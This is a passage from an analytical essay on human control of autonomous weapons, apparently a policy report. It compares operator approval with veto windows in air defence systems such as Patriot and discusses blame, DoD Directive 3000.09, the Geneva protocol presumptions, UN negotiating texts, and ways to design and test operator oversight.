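### Approval by reflex

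A defender of the veto can reply that consent is often no better. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would exercise "little, if any, judgment". If the operator approves everything, the system's proposal is in practice enough for a launch, and the argument about vetoes seems to apply to approvals too.

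Under management by consent, an operator who approves proposals reflexively still has engagement authority, because nothing launches without her approval, but she exercises it badly. She could start exercising it properly with the next proposal if she has the time and the evidence. An operator with a two-second veto window can't do that however hard she tries. Under management by consent, the weapon also doesn't fire if the operator fails to act, for example because she faints or can't decide.

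Under management by consent, the weapon doesn't fire if the operator doesn't answer. How much this helps depends on which proposals she leaves unanswered. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that she approves 950 by reflex and leaves 50 unanswered. If those 50 are a random selection, one of them is wrong on average. Consent then leads to 19 wrong shots, compared with 20 under management by exception with an operator who never vetoes. It prevents only one wrong shot and leaves 49 valid targets unengaged. If she instead hesitates when something looks odd, and 10 of the wrong proposals are among the 50, consent halves the number of wrong shots. Reflexive approval is therefore most dangerous when even a strange case doesn't interrupt it.

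The US delegation also concluded that people can implement judgement through automation. This is true of the judgement used to set criteria and choose modes, but someone who approves a class of targets has not approved a particular shot.

### Blame for not vetoing

Under management by exception, a wrong shot follows from something the operator didn't do, rather than something she did, as under consent, so blaming her requires showing that she could have acted. Devitt lists the usual conditions for moral blame: the person was free to decide, knew enough, was capable of making the decision, and could foresee its consequences. Coercion is an excuse, and so are circumstances that made the decision impossible. Inagaki and Sheridan warn, in terms that fit veto windows closely, that if there was extremely little time, it may be unwise to hold a person responsible for safety just because the rules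 gave her full authority.

By these standards, an operator deserves blame if she had twenty seconds, saw evidence that the track was a friendly aircraft, and let the countdown finish because she didn't bother to check. She doesn't deserve blame if she had only two seconds or if the display hid the evidence. If she had left her post to make a phone call, she couldn't have vetoed the launch, but she is to blame for leaving. It is harder to judge her if her attention drifted after many uneventful hours. She had a duty to watch, but her superiors share the fault because they gave her a task that people are known to do badly.

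The same test counts against the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director after the F/A-18 shootdown, because he probably had too little time to terminate the engagement. He might still be to blame on a separate charge of not knowing which mode the batteries were in.

Fear of blame can also discourage operators from using a veto. If an operator vetoes an engagement and the object turns out to be a missile, everyone knows who stopped the interceptor. If she stays silent and the object was a friendly jet, she can say there wasn't time to intervene, and often that will be true. A force that mainly punishes visible mistakes therefore teaches its operators not to veto. Under management by consent, the same fear would make them reluctant to approve engagements.

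When the operator has an excuse, attention should move to the people who chose the mode, the criteria and the length of the window, since they usually had days or months to think. Devitt proposes that they record their decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deployment, they would work through each decision at human speed in slowed-down simulations of fast systems. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what those people had authorised.

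The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a commander's directive affects the people in someone else's aircraft, whereas patients decide only about their own bodies. A directive would still make responsibility easier to trace. If a commander approved broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile after a simulation showed that they also matched a returning jet, he could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk if the battery later fired at one.

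But Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this. If nobody could have foreseen the error, the commander has the same excuse as the operator, and it may be right to blame neither. If the error was foreseeable, the fault lies with those who put the battery into service without testing for it, even if the only person named in the log is the operator who didn't veto the engagement.

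## How law and policy treat approval and veto

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the development and use of weapons with autonomous functions. It classifies a weapon that picks its own targets and fires at them as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. On this point, US policy matches the view of critics of veto windows.

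### Directive 3000.09

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that works only by exception is therefore autonomous, and one that works only by consent is semi-autonomous if the operator's approval counts as selecting the target.

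An operator needs to do little to count as selecting targets under the directive. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, and choose the moment to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. The directive also requires training and displays that make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. But the classification doesn't depend on how carefully the operator uses them, so a weapon whose operator approves every target by reflex is still semi-autonomous.

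Approval can also cover a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type of aircraft. An officer who approves fire on four aircraft on her screen has selected the targets herself, but if she approves fire on any aircraft of that model for the next hour, the weapon selects them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, an approval of particular targets has in effect become an approval of a class.

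The classification matters mainly because of a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. For lethal weapons, the rule works out like this:

| How the weapon works | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at targets an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects and fires, operator can stop it, exempt defensive use | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
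| Selects and fires, operator can stop it, any other use | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Selects and fires, nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

The main exemption is for local defence against sudden or massed attacks on bases with people in them, or on crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. The targets must be equipment, not people. An aircraft seems to count as equipment even with a crew aboard, so this limit would not protect the pilot of a misidentified jet. A weapon with both approval and veto modes, like Patriot, counts as autonomous whichever mode the crew selects, but using it to defend an airfield against missiles would fit the exemption.

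A weapon without a veto could not use this exemption, so the veto has legal value. But the exemption applies to the attacks that leave operators the least time to use a veto, and the directive sets no minimum time for using it. Operators must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which limits damage but does not guarantee time to think. A gun that its crew could stop only after one wrong burst might meet this requirement if the department considered the damage from one burst acceptable.

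Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. This seems backwards, because if the battery holds fire by mistake, only a drone is lost. By the earlier break-even calculation, that smaller loss gives less reason to fire without approval.

All weapons under the directive, including exempt ones, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

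These definitions may already be out of date. On 8 June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had told the military to adopt AI faster. A White House memorandum, apparently the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security. That would put the deadline in early September. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

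### Sharkey's case against the veto

Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would go much further than the Pentagon. He reduces Sheridan's ten levels of automation to five for weapons:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses among them.
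3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a restricted time to veto.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal and would accept level 2 if the person has time to deliberate properly. He rejects the other three.

Sharkey's case against level 4 has a psychological part and a legal part. Under time pressure, he argues, people fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt, favours whatever the computer suggests, and ignores evidence that is missing from the screen. This argument is good against short veto windows but weak against long ones. It also counts against approval, and Sharkey rejects level 3 for much the same reason. He cites an experiment by Cummings in which people approving a computer's recommendations for Tomahawk missiles became significantly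 less accurate when the recommendations were wrong.

Only the legal part of Sharkey's argument distinguishes veto from approval. At level 4, the veto level, an attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, so it proceeds even if doubts remain unresolved. Sharkey argues that this undermines the presumptions that protect civilians in the law of armed conflict.

His example does not suit that argument. He blames the Patriot shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18, which he misdates to 2004, on the demand for a fast veto. But the official wording suggests that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot, which would make it a level 3 failure. The victims were also military aircrew, so presumptions about civilians do not cover them.

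Sharkey's conditions for acceptable control are also very demanding. The operator must have full awareness of the target area when she starts a specific attack. An air defence crew looking at symbols rarely has that awareness, whether it approves engagements or vetoes them, so his conditions would forbid most defence against ballistic missiles as well as the dangerous uses of a veto.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose requiring the stricter levels of control for every weapon unless states agree internationally on an exception and list it. They propose this default because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could list an exception only if they were all convinced that, even with looser control, people could still prevent indiscriminate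 attacks, answer for crimes, and make the moral decisions themselves.

A veto could then be acceptable for certain defences against incoming missiles. Directive 3000.09 reaches a similar result for local defence, but it lets the US military judge its own weapons, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would make it persuade other states, which is a stronger safeguard but much slower. The exceptions would need careful drafting. An exception allowing Patriot to fire at ballistic missiles unless stopped would have covered the engagement that killed the F/A-18's pilot, because the system had labelled the track a ballistic missile. Limiting the exception to airspace closed to aircraft would have excluded that engagement.

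### Doubt about civilians

The presumptions Sharkey has in mind are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Protocol defines "attacks" to include acts of violence in defence, so these rules also apply to defensive weapons.

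Suppose an automatic gun guards the airfield's perimeter road, and a lorry drives towards the gate at night without lights. The software labels it a vehicle bomb, but the operator thinks it may be a farmer's. Under management by consent, the gun doesn't fire unless she approves, so her doubt is enough to prevent the attack, as the presumption of civilian status requires. Under management by exception, the gun fires unless she vetoes the attack. She can do that if she has a few seconds and her orders allow a veto for reasonable doubt. If she needs proof that the driver is a civilian, her orders have reversed the presumption.

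If she has fainted or is watching another gate, nobody applies the presumption to this lorry unless the people who set the criteria built it in. They could program the gun to hold fire whenever the evidence is mixed, or limit automatic fire to things that civilians don't resemble, such as a mortar shell in flight. A veto therefore cannot satisfy the presumption alone, but it may when combined with narrow criteria. Sharkey's legal argument seems to me right about lorries but largely irrelevant to mortar shells.

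Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that a weapon will be held when the target is in doubt. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* treated his doubt about an aircraft, which turned out to be an airliner, as a reason to fire, although the ship's weapons would not have fired without his approval.

States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that Article 50 applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. An operator guarding a barracks could rely on that declaration to let the countdown finish. In air defence, lawyers can also dispute how far these rules cover an airliner in flight, because Article 49 applies them mainly to civilians and civilian objects on land. Article 57 separately requires all reasonable precautions to spare civilians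 in operations at sea or in the air.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A veto is well suited to this duty because it is meant to stop something already under way. Approval alone does not satisfy the duty. An operator who approves a shot and then sees children climb out of the targeted lorry needs a way to stop the attack as much as an operator working by exception does.

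The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins only when the mistake becomes apparent. Almost nothing will become apparent within a two-second window, so the operator will hardly ever breach the duty, and it will hardly ever protect anyone. Britain's declaration explicitly limits the duty to people with both the authority and the "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. An operator whose veto window is too short to use has the authority but not the practical possibility.

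Those who plan or decide on an attack have a separate duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify the target. If a commander gives an operator two seconds to veto an engagement when twenty were feasible, the commander has probably failed in that duty. Legal responsibility thus falls on whoever chose the mode and the veto window, which roughly matches the conclusion of the argument over engagement authority.

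More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, Russia, China, Ukraine and Kuwait. The United States and Iran have signed it without ratifying it, and Israel and India have not joined. Türkiye is not a party either, according to its delegate in a United Nations transcript from September 2026. Customary law binds states whatever treaties they have joined, and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack is widely accepted as part of it. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The US Department of Defense long denied that it was customary law, but in 2023 revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

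### What the UN text asks for

A treaty on autonomous weapons could settle the matter more directly. The negotiating forum is a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December, classifies a weapon as lethal and autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. This covers management by exception, because the weapon can complete those steps without intervention even though the operator could intervene.

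The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but not for a person to approve each target. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, all of which people can decide in advance. They should also ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that switches itself off after an hour could comply even if nobody could stop it during that hour, so the draft does not strictly require a veto either. Deactivation is also less selective than a veto, since it ends all engagements instead of only the mistaken one.

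An earlier draft, from July 2024, also covered perfunctory approval by extending the description to weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation". In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed this as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 draft omits the clause, so a weapon whose operator presses "approve" for every target without looking may fall outside the description.

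In another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The point about speed is fair, but it weakens the argument that such weapons are acceptable because an operator supervises them. If the operator can't intervene meaningfully, the safeguards have to be in the criteria, the area and the testing.

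The December wording on deactivation may not be the final one, because UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three further drafts in 2026 before the final report. The chair reworded the paragraphs on human control as late as 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and the group adopted the report by consensus the next day.

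Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the report's description of autonomous weapons should be read in terms of what a system can do, not what its designers intended. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but that in practice an operator must make the final decision to engage. On the chair's reading, the drone could still count as autonomous, while the Pentagon could treat it as semi-autonomous if no mode is intended to work without that decision. The chair also said that a class of targets from which the system picks is not a "specific group of targets", which matches the American distinction between a particular formation and a type of target.

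The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for the July draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Its example of an excluded target is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. These limits would do more than a short veto window to prevent attacks on doubtful targets, because they would apply even when the operator is busy.

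None of this is binding yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that talks will continue until 2028.

### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). How such a principle affects a weapon with a veto window depends on what "authority" means. If a person must decide on each engagement, the principle requires management by consent. If the power to stop an engagement is enough, it also permits a two-second veto, though the separate proposal for a five-second minimum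 would rule that out in the cases it covers.

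## Designing and testing consent and veto arrangements

Laws and directives can require human judgement, but engineers and commanders still have to choose the defaults, timers and displays. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, reproduces a NATO research group's attempt to turn that obligation into system requirements. One of these is that a system must give a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The group left each project to replace "sufficient" with a measurable figure. A battery's designers can make that figure easier to meet in several ways, but each has a drawback.

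### A default for each type of target

A battery that fires by default at incoming missiles but needs approval to fire at crewed aircraft has the better default for each, provided it classifies targets correctly. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 2003, both of which it had classified as missiles.

Designers can reduce this risk by having the system fire by default only at tracks that no aircraft could produce. A minimum speed of 1,500 metres per second would be enough, because no crewed aircraft in service flies that fast. But the object in the airfield example, at 250 metres per second, would then need approval even if it was a cruise missile. A speed rule also might not exclude a false track caused by radar interference, and Hawley came to attribute the F/A-18 shootdown to such a track.

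Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, proposes choosing the arrangement according to what a mistake could destroy. An autonomous system could reposition itself or collect sensor data on its own, but would need a person's authorisation to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. It would also pass the decision to a person whenever its inputs became less trustworthy. This is more flexible than a fixed list of target types, but the operator has to know whether the system will act on each track if she doesn't respond. Mixed levels of automation seem to have caused mode errors in the US Air Force's drone experiments, so each track would need at least a symbol showing its default.

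### A hold when identity is uncertain

Oktenli also wants a system to pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive within a set time. Similarly, under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits on time and area must end the engagement or request the operator's input.

A hold suits a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and can usually keep circling. It is riskier for an air defence battery, which may lose the airfield if it does nothing. An enemy who knows about the hold can also try to trigger it, for example by sending drones along the routes that friendly aircraft use.

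The software must also detect that the identity is uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another. Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis project, started with training images from the Middle East and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until it received images from there. A hold triggered by a low confidence score might therefore not start when the crew most needs it.

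A safer trigger is missing evidence, such as an unanswered identification query or a poor link to headquarters. The battery that shot down the Tornado had both problems. However, equipment often fails in war, so a battery with this trigger might hold fire for much of a battle.

### Longer windows and fewer countdowns

An operator who extends a countdown to wait for evidence may use up the time for a second interceptor. In the earlier example of a missile flying at 700 metres per second, she has 20.7 seconds until the last possible launch. If she wants to be able to fire again immediately after a miss, she must launch the first interceptor within about 12 seconds. Her screen should mark both deadlines.

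A limit on simultaneous countdowns keeps the operator from dividing her attention among too many missiles, but it doesn't give her time to review the rest. In the earlier example, five missiles arrived together and she had time to review two. With a limit of two, the battery has to fire at the other three without a countdown, hold fire, or pass them to another operator.

Firing without a countdown removes a veto that the operator could hardly have used. This makes sense for obvious missiles if the two countdowns go to the most doubtful tracks. But the software then has to rank tracks by doubt, and a friendly jet that fits the missile criteria perfectly would rank as the least doubtful.

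### Evidence against the engagement

Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise studies of how US Navy air defence personnel judge aircraft, and propose a display based on the findings. The studies identified 18 kinds of evidence, of which participants typically used 6 to 13. The most important were the aircraft's origin, its transponder reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial air route and its radar emissions. Participants started with an idea of what kind of aircraft it was, and the studies found no sign that they switched to another when the data conflicted with it. In about 36 percent of the cases with unexpected data, they explained the data in a way that let them keep the original idea.

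The proposed display lists each piece of evidence with its raw value and a bar showing how much it raises or lowers the threat rating, with the two kinds of bar on opposite sides. An airliner climbing inside an air corridor would probably have at least two bars lowering its rating, even if the crew had first taken it for a fighter. The overall rating appears as high, medium or low because the officers consulted thought a number would look more precise than it was.

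An operator with 3.5 seconds to look for contrary evidence can check the longest bars on such a display but not all 18 rows. The evidence for and against also comes from the same data, so a wrong altitude would distort both. Liebhaber and Feher report that their rating algorithm agreed fairly well with 17 experienced people (a correlation of 0.71), but agreement with people who cling to a first impression does not show that the ratings are correct. They had not tested whether the display prevents mistaken engagements.

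*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other remedies for perfunctory approval. One is to make people form their own judgement before they see the recommendation. An operator might have to mark a track as friendly, hostile or unclear before the battery shows its label, which would take seconds she may not have. Another is to require a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Where commanders demand reasons only for refusals, this would stop approval from being the easier choice, but the operator would have to record her reasons after the battle.

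### A warning that the next action will fire

In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director ordered the launchers readied without realising that this would cause one to fire. The control for readying a launcher could display a warning showing which track the battery is about to engage, and require a second press. Whoever gives the order would also need to see the warning, since the director was at a different post from the crews.

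Requiring a second press adds about a second. The larger drawback is that people get into the habit of pressing through a warning that appears every time they change a setting. The warning should therefore appear only when the action will cause a launch.

### Consent unless almost no time is left

Cowen and Williams prefer consent except when almost no time is left, and would always require it during testing, training and early deployment, before any move towards greater autonomy. To keep approval from becoming a formality, they would show operators the steps behind a recommendation and make them criticise it, ask what-if questions and plan for contingencies. Most of this would have to happen before a raid, because an engagement usually doesn't allow enough time.

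They do not specify how little time counts as almost none. A natural threshold is the time a crew needs for a proper review, such as the 18 seconds within which the operator in the earlier illustration finished 95 percent of her reviews. But with that threshold, the battery works by exception only when the window is too short for a reliable veto, so the safety of friendly aircraft depends mainly on the criteria loaded beforehand.

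Cowen and Williams also want an automated system to warn its operator and reduce its level of automation before it fails. In their example, an uncrewed boat has to hold its position to launch a weapon while seaweed fouls its propeller. The boat compensates with more engine power, so it seems to work normally until it can't compensate any more. They want the operator to learn early that the boat is compensating and how fast the problem is growing.

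Suppose 95 percent of friendly aircraft normally answer a battery's identification queries. The battery could warn its crew when the share falls to 80 percent, and at 60 percent require their approval before engaging any track that resembles an aircraft. The *Gettysburg*'s strike group had repeated identification failures before the ship fired on two friendly jets, so an early warning might have made the crew trust its air picture less.

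Stepping down to a less automated mode gives the operator more decisions just as her information gets worse, and she may not notice that the mode has changed. An enemy could also force the change by jamming the identification signals. Cowen and Williams propose a testbed for automated strike planning but report no results.

### Control before the engagement

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues for deciding in advance which errors are acceptable instead of relying on last-moment approval. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers must judge each white van they see by its movements, its timing and how close it is to known threats. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model, and that if the situation is so new that the model fails, a single operator under pressure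 is unlikely to do better.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly proposes replacing occasional interventions with rules embedded in the system. Boardman and McNeish take a more limited view, accepting that real-time supervision may be impossible when an enemy jams communications, when a system must respond too quickly, or when there are more systems than people can watch. Limits set beforehand may then be the only control available.

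Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, agree that authority moves towards design and authorisation as weapons become more autonomous. But they consider passive monitoring insufficient and want compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold. Their objection counts against Santoro's plan to have operators watch for signs that the whole system is drifting, because people are poor at monitoring for long periods. The Modern War Institute has also published the opposite case, in which Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment and opens with a firefight his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan.

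An operator can be useful without being better than the software, which Santoro overlooks in discussing new situations. Suppose the software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, and an operator working alone would make 100. If she catches 5 of the software's mistakes, she prevents 5 wrong shots, though she may also stop some correct ones. She is most likely to catch mistakes if she has information the software lacks.

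Decisions made in advance can also be wrong, as Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were in the Tornado case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that testers of software agents cannot list every possible failure in advance, so people have to assess the agents while they run. A battery has far fewer possible actions than such an agent, but its designers can't list everything that might fly past it either.

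Neither side has much evidence. Santoro presents no data, although the Patriot record and the experiments in which people approved bad proposals support his doubts about late checks. Cowen and Williams can point to the 2002 drone experiment that favoured consent, but a follow-up found no difference. Research on overseeing AI in general has the same weakness, since most of it consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about how many wrong proposals a crew would stop, and armies could measure that.

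### Inserting known errors

Airports already make this kind of measurement. Their X-ray machines add fake threats to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message that she missed one, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. She also gets a message when she detects a fake, or when she raises an alarm and the machine has not added one.

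Trainers could test an air defence crew in an exercise, with the launchers disconnected, by feeding the battery simulated traffic and inserting recommendations they know are wrong, such as one that labels a returning jet as a missile. The crew must be able to find evidence of each seeded error, perhaps in a flight schedule or a change of altitude, because otherwise catching it would be a matter of luck. Seeding errors during real operations would be dangerous, because a crew that expected fakes might veto a real interception.

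*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends comparing a neutral condition with an explicit audit. Trainers could do the same by running a test with and without telling the crew to look for mistakes. If the crew stops 30 percent of the errors without the instruction and 80 percent with it, the crew can recognise errors but isn't looking for them. If it stops 30 percent both times, it probably needs better information or training.

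The trainers should record when the operator opened each track, when she decided and when her command took effect. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. The recorded times help distinguish an error the operator missed from one she tried to stop too late. In some runs, the simulation should continue after the decision window closes. Otherwise the trainers record only decisions made in time, which makes the crew seem faster than it is.

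They should then repeat the test with more tracks, and with distractions such as a senior officer demanding a report by radio. Sessions also need to be long. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, and fell faster as the shift went on. A short demonstration would miss most of that decline.

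### Why a low veto rate proves nothing

Commanders might prefer to skip such tests and count how often operators veto engagements in real operations. Suppose the rate is 1 percent, or 10 vetoes in 1,000 proposals, and all 10 were correct. At least three situations would produce it:

| Wrong proposals | Share stopped | Vetoes | Wrong shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
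| 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

The operator is perfect in the first row and nearly useless in the last, but the veto rate is the same. The rate is informative only if someone also knows how many proposals were wrong. In an exercise with seeded errors, the trainers know this number because they inserted the errors. For real engagements, investigators could follow a recommendation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and audit a sample of cases where the operator agreed.

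### An example with 200 errors

Suppose trainers show a crew 200 seeded errors with one track on the screen at a time, and another 200 with six tracks at once. The crew stops 150 in the first test and 40 in the second, so its catch rate falls from 75 to 20 percent. If the errors are independent, the 95 percent confidence ranges are about 69 to 80 percent and 15 to 26 percent, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ranges are somewhat wider if a few operators account for most of the errors.

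If 20 of every 1,000 proposals in real operations were wrong, a battery working by exception would take about 5 wrong shots at the lower load and 16 at the higher load of six tracks. With nobody at the console it would take all 20, so the veto would prevent only 4 at the higher load.

The records can help explain the drop. If the operator judges each track she reviews as well as before, a catch rate of 20 percent means she finishes reviewing about 1.6 of every six tracks. If the records confirm this, she needs fewer countdowns or more time. If they show that she opened all six, she was probably checking each too superficially, and a clearer display might help.

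If the operator does review only 1.6 of every six tracks, the same crew working by consent would take about 1 wrong shot per 1,000 proposals, compared with 16 by exception, but would also leave about 720 valid targets unengaged. The test therefore measures how many tracks the operator reviews, which would otherwise be a guess, but doesn't settle which default is better.

The trainers also need to know how many correct proposals the crew stopped. An operator who vetoed three-quarters of all proposals at random would also stop about 150 of the 200 errors, along with three-quarters of the correct proposals.

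To set a limit on simultaneous countdowns, the commander should choose a minimum catch rate before the test, such as 60 percent. The crew meets that rate with one track but not with six, so the trainers would repeat the test with two, three, four and five. If the crew stops 65 percent of the errors with three tracks and 50 percent with four, the limit is three. That limit may still be too high, because errors are frequent in an exercise and probably keep the crew more alert than real operations would.

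The limit also applies only to crews like the one in the test. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for further testing. A less experienced crew could lower the catch rate just as much without any change to the weapon.
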